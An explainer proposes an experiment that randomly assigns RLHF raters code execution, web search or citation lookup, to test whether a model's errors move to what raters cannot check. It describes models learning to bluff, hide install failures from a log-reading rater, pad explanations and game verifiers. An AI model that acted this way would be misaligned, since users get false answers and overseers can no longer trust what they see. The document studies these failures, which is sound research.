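# Randomizing raters' verification tools to test whether model errors migrate

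## How raters train a language model, and what tools they can be given

Randomizing raters' verification tools is a proposed experiment on how feedback shapes the errors of a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly by asking people which of the model's answers they prefer, then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some raters can run the code in an answer or search the web before they judge it, while others have only the text. The experiment would assign these tools to raters at random, train a copy of the same model on each group's ratings, and compare the copies' errors. Researchers have tried parts of this, sometimes with AI models in place of people, but no published study appears to have run the whole experiment with human raters.

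### From an answer to a trained model

Suppose a user asks for a short Python function that checks whether a year is a leap year, with a little history and a source. The model replies with a function whose only line of logic is `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0`. It adds that Britain switched to the Gregorian calendar in 1782 and cites a journal article for the claim that the switch removed eleven days from September.

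Each part of this answer, referred to below as answer A, contains an error. The function leaves out the exception for years divisible by 400, so it returns `False` for 2000, which was a leap year. The date given for Britain's switch is wrong, since Britain switched in 1752. The figure of eleven days is right, but the cited article (invented, like the rest of the example) covers only the calendar of the French Revolution, so it does not support the claim.

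Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses raters' opinions about such answers to train a model. It starts with a model that developers have already taught to answer questions by showing it good examples. The model being trained is called the *policy*, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. A language model's actions are the next words of its answer.

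The policy first writes two or more answers to the same question. It picks words partly at random, so the answers differ. Suppose answer B has a correct function and the right year, is four lines long and cites no source.

A *rater* then compares A with B. Raters are people, or AI models standing in for them, who score or compare answers to produce training feedback. Rating scales vary. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public set of about 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", then averaged the three judgments that agreed most. Whatever the scale, one number covers the whole answer, so if A wins, the number doesn't show whether it won for its code, its history or its look of scholarship. Lambert (2025) also points out, in the textbook *Reinforcement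 Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

Training needs scores for far more answers than people can read, so developers fit a *reward model*: a second network, usually a modified copy of the language model, that predicts the raters' judgments. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The standard way to tie these numbers to the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

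P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being chosen. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A three times in four, the fitted scores will differ by about 1.1. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI project that trained a model to answer questions with a web browser, used about 16,000 comparisons for this fitting.

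The usual reward model receives only the text of the answers and the rater's choice, not what the rater looked up, so it can only learn patterns in that text. If raters who run code keep rejecting functions like A's, the reward model may learn to penalize the missing exception. It may also learn to penalize a harmless feature that happens to occur with it.

In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. Most recipes subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities drift from the starting model's (a "KL penalty"). Nakano and colleagues added one because a policy can otherwise over-optimize, meaning its scores climb while its answers stop improving. This step involves no raters and no verification tools such as a calendar or a Python interpreter.

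Developers usually repeat the procedure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as an ongoing process in which preference data and reward models keep changing. In an early example, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers gave raters updated models about once a week for five weeks. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the raters' comparisons. The difference matters little here because the raters' choices still supply the training signal.

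### What a rater sees with each tool

A *verification tool* is anything that lets a rater test an answer against something outside it. The three that matter here are code execution, web search and citation lookup. Each suits a different *error class*, which is the group of mistakes that tool could expose. Answer A has one error from each class.

With no tool, the rater has only the question and the two answers. A is longer and has a reference, and its code looks tidy. To catch the errors, the rater would have to remember the 400-year rule and British history, and memory would not help with an article the rater has not read. Many raters have worked this way. In 2022, Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more "helpful and honest" of two replies. The company told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web links that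 did not work. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, crowdworkers compared answers about 266 common misconceptions and were told not to check facts with outside sources.

Code execution adds a button that runs the snippet. A rater who enters 2000 gets `False` and knows that something is wrong, but one who tries only 2024 gets `True` and misses the error. Running the code doesn't help either rater spot the wrong year or the stray citation in the response. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where users see the output of both models' programs side by side and can edit the code or click through a running application before they vote.

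A rater with web search can find 1752 in a minute, and Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the internet for this purpose. Search will also find information about leap years, and a patient rater might compare A's function with one from a programming site. But search can't run the function, so the rater won't see it fail.

Citation lookup opens the cited source next to the claim. Here, the rater finds an article about revolutionary France. Nakano and colleagues used a similar setup. Their model had to collect passages from web pages as it browsed, and raters judged the answer using those passages, which spared them what the researchers called a "difficult and subjective process of independent research". The lookup shows whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. If A had cited an inaccurate web page that also gave 1782, the lookup would have shown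 a match.

Raters can sometimes catch an error without the tool meant for its class. Someone with a search engine can look up the title of the article, and a good programmer can spot the missing exception by eye. Saying that raters "can check" a class of error means that their tool makes those errors much easier to catch, though they may still catch errors in the other classes.

### Evidence and verdicts

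Wang and colleagues allowed their raters a search engine but prohibited language-model tools. Both might help with the date in answer A. A search engine returns pages that the rater still has to read and judge, while an AI assistant can return the decision itself, such as "the year is wrong, prefer B". A rater who accepts that decision passes on another model's judgment, and a policy trained on such ratings will pick up the assistant's blind spots along with the rater's. Here, "verification tool" therefore means something that returns outside evidence, and help that delivers a verdict is called AI assistance. If an experiment mixed the two, researchers could not tell which of them had changed the errors.

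The distinction has some experimental support. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, built a fact-checking assistant that could show raters its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence score separately. On the sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, raters who saw only the search results and quotes did better than unaided raters, and they did not get worse where the assistant's judgment was wrong. Raters who saw its overall judgment together with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, over-relied on it and did get worse there. Even the evidence was filtered by AI, because a model had chosen the quotes.

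### Raters that are AI models

AI models now do much of the rating. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method in the research literature and attributes this to price. One human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a strong AI model produces one for less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI ratings have little noise and more bias. Bias is the greater concern for an experiment about which errors go unseen, because it is systematic and more data will not average it out.

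AI raters can have the same tools as people. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that learns to write and run code while it rates. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol grades the submitted code by inspecting and running it, and can open the finished application in a browser and take screenshots. That grader is used to evaluate models, not to train them. Zhuo and colleagues found that most of the AI judges they tried agreed with human votes more often when given execution results. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 56.7% to 62.3%, but InternVL3-78B's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

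A rater that checks facts can be a model with retrieved documents. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a verifier model looks for contradictions between an answer and documents retrieved for it. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the verifier finds none and 0 if it finds any. The verifier's verdict is used directly as the training signal, without a separate reward model that imitates it.

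An AI rater may also fail to use its tools. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a code judge that could test programs in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running code. About 85% of the training programs were wrong. When the judge was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it could do well by guessing "wrong", and its tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one. The researchers then gave little reward for a correct "wrong" verdict unless the judge also produced an input that made the program fail. Human raters paid by the task have a similar incentive to guess instead of using their tools.

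### Why the tools have to be handed out by lot

Training commonly checks some kinds of answers more strictly than others. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a setup that runs programs against test cases, requires many mathematical answers to match a known solution exactly, and scores answers to search tasks with a reward model fitted to preferences, which predicts what raters would like.

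The experiment is meant to test whether a policy trained by raters who can check only some kinds of error makes fewer errors overall, or whether its errors move to what the raters cannot check. Suppose the raters of answer A can run code and nothing else. After thousands of such comparisons, the policy will probably write better functions. Its dates and citations might stay as unreliable as before. They might also improve, if training favors care in general, or get worse, if confident dates and impressive references help answers win and nobody catches the false ones. Here, "migration" means that dates and citations get worse while code gets better.

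Comparing existing models whose raters had search or code execution with existing models whose raters did not would be cheaper. The first obstacle is that outsiders rarely know which tools the raters had. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully public human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that outsiders don't know the balance of human and AI ratings for the latest models.

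Even full records of which tools raters had would not isolate the tools' effect, because the tools vary along with other things. Wang and colleagues sent coding tasks to people with experience as software engineers and told their general raters to skip anything with non-trivial code. The two pools also worked on questions from different collections. If a model trained on the engineers' ratings wrote better code, the cause could be the engineers themselves, the questions or whatever tools the engineers had. Nakano and colleagues gave their raters references, but they also gave their policy a web browser, and nearly all of the questions came from one Reddit forum. A developer may also introduce a tool because a model keeps making the kind of mistake the tool exposes, and then the models with the best-equipped raters could look the most error-prone.

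Comparing raters within a single dataset has the same problem. When search is optional, the raters who use it are likely to be more careful, and they are likely to look up claims that already seem odd. Their ratings would differ from other raters' even if the search engine returned nothing.

Random assignment removes these explanations. If raters are randomly given code execution, search, citation lookup or no tool, then skill, patience and background are balanced across the groups on average, as are traits nobody measured. Every group rates answers to the same questions, and every policy starts as the same model and goes through the same training, so a difference in final errors that is too large to be chance has to come from the tools. Some raters will never use the tool they are given, but the comparison has to include them. For code execution, that means comparing everyone assigned it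 with everyone assigned no tool. Dropping the raters who never used it would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removes.

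## Why errors might move to what raters cannot check

When raters miss an error, they can approve the answer as readily as a correct one, and sometimes more readily, because a false answer can sound more confident than an honest one. A simple calculation with invented approval rates shows how training on such approval could shift errors from one class to another.

### When a bluff pays

Suppose a user asks which year Britain switched to the Gregorian calendar, and the policy gets the year right only some of the time. It could give a hedged answer: the switch came in the mid-eighteenth century, and the user should look up the exact year. Raters find this a little unsatisfying and approve it 60% of the time. It could also bluff, which here means stating something false with confidence, such as "1782". Raters approve 90% of the bluffs they don't catch and none of those they do. If d is the detection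 rate, the share of bluffs that raters catch, then:

approval of the hedged answer = 0.6

approval of the bluff = 0.9 × (1 − d)

Bluffs and hedges earn equal approval when raters catch one third of the bluffs. Raters who catch a quarter of the bluffs still approve 67.5% of them, so training favors bluffing. Raters who catch half approve 45%, so training favors hedging. A tool that raises detection from 5% to 25% helps the raters, but training still favors bluffing.

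The share of bluffs that raters must catch before hedging earns more approval than bluffing also depends on how they treat doubt. This threshold equals 1 − h/c, where h is the approval rate for hedged answers and c is the rate for uncaught bluffs. If c is 90% and raters approve only 30% of hedged answers, they have to catch two thirds of the bluffs. If they approve 75% of hedged answers, they have to catch only one sixth. Telling raters to accept honest uncertainty can therefore partly substitute for giving them a search engine.

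Calling an answer a "bluff" does not imply that the model intends to deceive, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the network represents them as false.

### How catching one bluff can encourage another

Some questions allow more than one kind of bluff, such as the request behind answer A, which asked for a leap-year function and some history. Suppose the policy can respond with an honest answer, a code bluff (a function that looks finished but fails) or a factual bluff (a false date stated with confidence). Suppose also that each answer's reward is its approval rate, and that the policy chooses each answer with probability proportional to exp(reward/0.2).

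That rule comes from the KL penalty, the charge for drifting away from the starting model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the standard formula for a policy trained all the way to its optimum under such a penalty:

P(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(reward/β)

P_start is the starting model's probability of the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, β is 0.2 and the starting model writes all three kinds of answer equally often.

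Without tools, raters catch 10% of each kind of bluff, so each kind earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Code execution raises detection of code bluffs to 70%, which cuts their reward to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, while the other kind still earns 0.81.

| Answer | Reward without tools | Share without tools | Reward with code execution | Share with code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 15% | 0.60 | 25% |
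| Code bluff | 0.81 | 43% | 0.27 | 5% |
| Factual bluff | 0.81 | 43% | 0.81 | 71% |

Total bluffing falls from 85% to 75%, but factual bluffing rises from 43% to 71%, even though raters judge dates exactly as they did before. The policy has to write something in place of the code bluffs, and a factual bluff still earns more reward than an honest answer. Since neither reward changed, the policy still produces about 2.9 factual bluffs for every honest answer. Code bluffs fall by 38 percentage points, of which 28 go to factual bluffs and 10 to honest answers.

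The tool has helped if all bluffs are equally harmful, but it has made the policy worse if a factual bluff does more than about 1.35 times the harm of a code bluff.

The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose it is honest half the time and writes code bluffs 45% of the time and factual bluffs only 5%. The same tool then raises the share of honest answers from 26% to 69% and the share of factual bluffs from 7% to 20%. Factual bluffs still become more common, but honest answers increase more.

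In this model, errors don't migrate unless some prompts allow both kinds of bluff. When coding prompts allow only an honest answer or a code bluff, and history prompts allow only an honest answer or a factual bluff, giving raters code execution cuts bluffing on the coding prompts from 74% to 16% and leaves it at 74% on the history prompts.

### What the rater sees and what is true

The arithmetic takes detection rates as given, whereas *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts a step earlier, with what raters can observe. In its model, a policy produces a sequence of states, which is everything that really happened, and each sequence has a true return, G. The rater sees only part of the sequence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. The rater then judges the sequence by its average return under that belief, G_obs. Averaging G over the sequences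 the policy produces gives its true performance, J, and averaging G_obs gives its apparent performance, J_obs.

Suppose an answer earns one point each for sound code, a correct date and a citation that supports its claim. Answer A fails on all three, so its true return G is 0. A rater who has only the text, and thinks each part is 80% likely to be sound, sees an apparent return G_obs of 2.4. If the rater runs the code and it fails, G_obs drops to 1.6. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, so it is 2.4 before the rater runs the code and 1.6 after. When G exceeds G_obs, the difference is the *underestimation error*.

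Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy's average overestimation error is higher, and so is its apparent performance.
- *Overjustification*: the policy's average underestimation error is lower, but so is its true performance. It has given up real value to make a good impression.

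Their examples involve an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. In one, the agent can discard error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't be sure whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden failure trains the agent to hide failures, which is deceptive inflation. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message. A rater who doubts that a missing message means success trains the agent to print a long log that the rater would rather not read, which is overjustification. In simulations of both examples, the agent switched behavior almost exactly where the mathematics predicted.

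The general theorem has four main assumptions:

- The same sequence always produces the same observation.
- Raters choose between sequences by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to apparent returns.
- There is no limit on the number of comparisons.
- The training method treats raters as if they had seen everything.

Under these assumptions, training produces a policy that maximizes J_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that does not maximize J_obs.

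The proof uses the fact that, for any sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's behavior, this difference equals J_obs − J. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true performance is wider. It must therefore have higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation than the truly best policy. Given how J and J_obs differ between the two policies, higher overestimation is deceptive inflation and lower underestimation is overjustification. The result also covers methods that train directly on comparisons without a reward model.

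The theorem does not establish migration, because it compares a trained policy with an ideal one, whereas migration is a difference between two policies whose raters had different tools. A tool could reduce every class of error without contradicting the proof. The theorem does show that raters with an incomplete view can keep rewarding appearances, even when they make no mistakes about what they can see.

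Raters' knowledge of the policy could weaken this pressure. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs would equal J if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. They call this unrealistic, but a rater who has learned that a model's dates are unreliable might reject confident dates without looking them up. Raters also need to understand what they see. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a rater can see an entire attempted mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. A tool that lets raters see more therefore helps only if they can interpret what it shows.

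### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and focus on the tested skills.

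In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task (task 1) and an unmeasured one (task 2). The best rate of pay for the measured task is proportional to:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task gets harder for the worker as effort on it grows. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay less for the measured one. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and paying more for the measured task helps both.

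Measured and unmeasured qualities can compete so strongly for a worker's time that any bonus for the measured ones is a mistake. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail cannot. In their model, if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured qualities, and time spent on punctuality is taken from them, the best contract pays no bonus for punctuality.

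For answer A, accurate code and accurate dates might compete or support each other. They would support each other if training on code taught the policy to be careful in general. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that they compete. They model an AI system as having a fixed amount of effort to divide among several dimensions of quality, and prove that it puts too little into the dimensions its evaluators don't score.

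Wang and Huang's setup also predicts how a new tool for raters would shift a policy's effort. Suppose code, dates and citations matter equally, half of the policy's behavior follows its evaluation, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With nothing scored, each gets a third of the effort. If raters start scoring code, it gets two thirds, and dates and citations get a sixth each. But dates and citations lose effort only because the total is fixed. A policy that has learned the 400-year rule for leap years doesn't obviously have less capacity left for remembering dates. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion weakens when the same effort improves several kinds of quality.

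People shift their misreporting when authorities check only part of what they report. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent to firms whose reported revenue was lower than other records showed. Most firms ignored them. Those that amended their returns reported more revenue, but they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so they paid little more tax. The added costs were often hard to verify, and the most common category was "Other Administrative Costs". The returns covered past business, so the firms could change only what they reported.

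Reporting false costs is a nearly perfect substitute for hiding revenue, because both reduce the same taxable profit, whereas a false date is a much looser substitute for broken code. The tax case therefore shows that errors migrate when they are easy to swap, but not how easily a language model would swap one kind of error for another.

### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

If errors migrated, the developer's own training statistics might not show it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check replaces the reward model and scores each answer 1 or 0. They assume a fixed check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call accepted errors.

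They first ask when accepted errors make up a growing share, q, of all accepted answers. In an idealized form of training with tiny, exact steps, the share grows if and only if:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

Each s is the direction in the network's parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of a group of answers. G stands for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. The last term is never negative, and with the directions held fixed it grows with q, because errors that already earn reward influence training. The first term can have either sign, and is positive when the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if raters keep rejecting vague answers, a policy might learn to sound definite, which could raise the probability of false dates more than that of true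 ones.

Errors can make up a growing share of accepted answers without reducing the number of correct answers, because the check may also be accepting more answers overall. Correctness falls only when the shift toward errors outweighs the gain in acceptance. In a simulation where errors began as 10% of accepted answers, reward and correctness both rose. When errors began at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The researchers also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong sequence with the right ending, which the model could copy. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

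Moya and colleagues then prove that the training record alone cannot reveal accepted errors. Two worlds can have the same prompts, check and starting model, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the prompts, the answers and the check's verdicts, so the record has the same probability distribution in both worlds, down to the gradients. An alarm based only on this record would therefore go off just as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

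If a rater who cannot look up dates would approve "1782" whether or not it was true, the approval is not evidence that the date is right. Reward could therefore rise in the code-execution group whether the model's dates were getting better or worse. A developer who recognizes 1782 as wrong is using information from outside the record.

The paper also uses outside information as its remedy. When the researchers added correctness labels from audits to the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited. The experiment on raters needs an audit to measure the finished policies' errors, so the audit labels have to stay out of training. The paper's setup does not exactly match human raters, who do reject correct answers, including honest hedged ones, and whose standards can change as they work.

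### When errors should move

Errors migrate only if raters catch some kinds more often than others. In the three-option example, if raters caught 70% of each kind of bluff, honest answers would reach 72% and each kind of bluff would fall to 14%.

For errors to move to what raters can't check, raters must not only miss the errors but also prefer answers that contain them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task in which they could compute exactly which reasons mattered. They then trained it with faulty checkers. When one checker did not penalize irrelevant reasons, the model learned to pad its explanations, and the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A checker that looked only at the final decision soon gave every explanation full marks,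 and most training steps taught the model nothing. Gaps in checking that did not change how the explanations ranked did little harm. By analogy, raters who can't check dates would push a model toward false ones mainly if they also preferred answers with confident dates.

For errors to migrate, one error must also be able to replace another. In the formula with exp(reward/β), this can happen only among answers to the same prompt, but one network writes the answers to every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others. Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems from a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. About 13% of the starting network's accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, because it kept rejecting that answer on the others. When it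 accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the average was 16%, though single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

If false code and false dates come from a common habit of overconfidence, rejecting one could reduce the other, even in prompts where they never compete, and this could work against migration. The experiment doesn't settle whether that happens in large models, because its shared errors were identical strings of digits rather than similar ways of going wrong. The results also depended on the size of the training steps. With the two largest step sizes, even the wrong answer accepted on a single problem became more common.

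Finally, optimization has to be strong enough for small differences in reward to matter. In the three-option example, the penalty β controls this. At β = 0.2, giving raters code execution raises factual bluffs from 43% to 71%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.05, they rise from 50% to 99%. With a stronger one, β = 1, they rise only from 36% to 42%, a change that an experiment with few training runs could easily miss.

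## How the experiment is laid out

The main version has four arms. An arm is a group of raters with a particular tool, together with the policies trained on that group's ratings. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose one starting policy and one set of prompts, and set some prompts aside for the end.
2. The starting policy writes two answers to each of the other prompts.
3. A random draw gives each rater no tool, code execution, web search or citation lookup. Raters keep that assignment throughout, and all four groups judge the same pairs of answers.
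4. The researchers fit a separate reward model to each group's ratings and train a separate copy of the starting policy against each one.
5. Each policy writes new answers, its own group rates them, and training continues for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Experts check every finished policy's answers to the reserved prompts, looking for every class of error. This is the *gold audit*.

A diagram of the experiment would show one box on the left for the starting policy, four parallel rows that each contain raters, a reward model and a policy, and one box on the right for the audit.

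Step 5 is included because raters who saw only the starting policy's answers would never see the bluffs that training makes common. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends alternating rating and training for a similar reason, so that raters know what the current policy can do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is a small precedent for steps 3 and 4. In that study, the researchers taught groups of people to judge behavior in a grid world by different rules, then fitted a separate reward function to each group's preferences.

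The auditors have all three tools and plenty of time, and they don't know which arm an answer comes from. They also audit the starting policy, to show whether training raised or lowered each class of error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) likewise hid from evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training. It also disabled copying in the coding interface so that evaluators couldn't paste a program into ChatGPT, a precaution that would suit the no-tool arm.

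### What the arms must share

In the three-option example, errors migrated only on prompts where the model could bluff in both ways. Most prompts should therefore resemble the request behind answer A, which called for working code, a checkable fact and a source in one reply. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of false claims in conversations, has 250 starting questions each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Each question covers only one of these subjects, so the experiment would have to combine them, for instance by asking for a dose calculator along with the guideline it follows. A minority of prompts should still cover a single subject. If false dates rise on pure history questions in the code-execution arm, the change must have spread through the shared network, because those questions gave the model no code bluff to replace.

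The policy's own tools must be identical in every arm. If only the search arm's policy could search the web, its dates would improve because it looked them up, and nobody could separate that from the effect of the ratings. The simplest option is to give no policy any tools, in training or in the audit. Giving every policy all the tools would be equally fair and closer to current products, but a policy that tests its code before answering would have few code errors left for the raters' tools to affect.

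The audit also needs a class of error that none of the three tools exposes. Suppose answer A ended with "I tested this function on every year since 1600". A rater can run the function but can't see whether the policy did. The researchers know it didn't, because none of the policies can run code, so these errors are easy to audit. If the audit left them out, giving raters all three tools might appear to have removed errors that training had actually shifted into claims like this one.

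Robotics provides some evidence for this worry. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a robot policy's task success rose by 10.2 percentage points after training against a learned reward model, but wrong-object failures also rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's signal of task completion raised success with no significant increase in those failures. In another case, a fixed AI judge accepted 31.1% of one type of failure at first and 50.0% of those that remained later, although training had not optimized against that judge. A policy can produce this increase without making any new errors if the errors it stops making are mostly ones the judge catches. The audit therefore has to measure both the number of errors per answer and the share of remaining errors that raters would miss.

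### Crossing the three tools

A *factorial design* gives each combination of the three tools to a different group of raters, which makes eight arms. Unlike the main design, it can show what happens when a rater has two tools. It also estimates each tool's effect more precisely from the same number of training runs. With eight runs, the main design has two per arm, so it estimates the effect of code execution by comparing two runs with two. The factorial design compares four runs with code execution to four without it, which halves the variance of the estimate. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* makes the same case for trials of therapy components, which often need far fewer participants when researchers test the components together.

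The estimate is an average over the other tools, and migration gives a reason to expect that the effect of one tool depends on which others the raters have. The earlier example can show this with a third bluff added, a citation that doesn't support its claim. As before, raters catch 10% of any bluff without the matching tool and 70% with it, and the other numbers stay the same. The shares of factual bluffs are then:

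| Raters' other tools | Without code execution | With code execution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 41.4% | +11.5 |
| Search | 2.8% | 4.5% | +1.7 |
| Citation lookup | 41.4% | 67.4% | +26.0 |
| Search and citation lookup | 4.5% | 12.2% | +7.7 |

Giving raters code execution lowers factual accuracy most when they can already check citations, because false facts are then the only kind of bluff that still works. The average change of +11.7 points does not describe any of the other three cases well.

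A *half fraction* reduces the expense of eight arms by running only four, such as the three one-tool arms and the arm with all the tools, which costs about as much as the main design. Stat-Ease's *What’s Behind Aliasing in Fractional-Factorial Designs*, an explainer from a statistics software company, shows that a half fraction merges the effect of each factor with the interaction between the other two. *The Role of Machine Learning and Design of Experiments*, a review of methods in biomaterials research, calls fractions appropriate only where such interactions are negligible. They aren't negligible in the example, where these four arms would estimate the effect of code execution on factual bluffs at +4.7 points and the other four would estimate it at +18.8. The two estimates of its effect on code bluffs are closer, at −34 and −44 points, and the true average is −39. A fraction could thus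 show which tools reduce the errors they expose, but it's a poor way to look for migration.

### Handing out tools by prompt

A much smaller version of the experiment trains a single policy. It randomly assigns the rater a tool for each comparison and trains one reward model on all the ratings. This is a good way to measure how a tool changes ratings, since the same people judge with and without it.

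This design is a weaker test of migration because the reward model receives only the text of the answers, so it averages over the tools. For example, if a quarter of the comparisons come with code execution, and raters catch 70% of code bluffs with it and 10% without, they catch 25% overall. That is below the one-third threshold from the earlier example, so bluffing about code would still raise the model's expected reward, though it would not in a separate arm where every comparison came with code execution.

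Researchers could still compare the prompts that were assigned code execution with the prompts that weren't, but results in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) suggest a problem with this. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with many different graders. One grader accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule that covered 35% of them. After training, it accepted 83–85% of its model's wrong answers to the training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, which is the rate expected by chance. Tools assigned to prompts at random follow no pattern either, so their effects might not appear in an audit that uses new prompts.

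Verdicts about a recognizable kind of question did carry over. The 750 training questions included 12 on the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model already answered correctly. After training, the Llama model refused to name 31% of the other former capitals it had known if the grader had rejected none of those 12 answers, and 85% if the grader had rejected four. A few prompts checked with a tool could therefore change the policy's answers to every similar prompt, including the ones meant for comparison. Assigning tools to whole topics would avoid the first obstacle, but chance would balance the topics only if there were many of them. Yue and Vance did not test whether such patterns spread the same way in longer, open-ended answers.

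### Adding or withdrawing a tool midway

In a switch design, the researchers copy each policy halfway through training. One copy continues as before, while the other gets raters who have gained or lost a tool. Both copies went through the same first half, so it can't explain any difference between them. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a similar layout for a coding model. The arms all began from the same checkpoint and trained for 40 more steps under different schemes of stricter checking. At that checkpoint, 24.2% of the model's training answers passed a weak check but failed the real tests.

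If errors migrate, withdrawing a tool should make the errors it never exposed rarer. In the three-option example, taking code execution away again would cut factual bluffs from 71% back to 43%. It is hard to think of another reason why training with less-informed raters would make a policy's dates more accurate.

Even if the errors didn't move back, migration could still have happened, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy still writes. With the weak penalty (β = 0.05), the three-option policy writes about two code bluffs in 100,000 answers once raters can run code. The graders in Yue and Vance's runs scored at most 30,720 answers each, so a run of that size would contain fewer than one code bluff on average. Adding search to the code-execution arm is a safer test, because the same policy still writes honest answers 1.5% of the time and training can reinforce them.

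The second half also needs new raters, since people who have used a search engine for weeks have learned which dates to distrust. For the same reason, the new reward models should learn only from ratings collected after the switch. The KL penalty should still measure drift from the original starting model, because resetting it at the switch would hold the policy close to the behavior it had just learned.

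### A tool with no useful information

Besides giving raters evidence, a tool makes them spend longer on each answer and perhaps feel more confident in their judgment. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) applies the idea of a placebo to software, where people may do better at a task merely because they believe a system is helping them.

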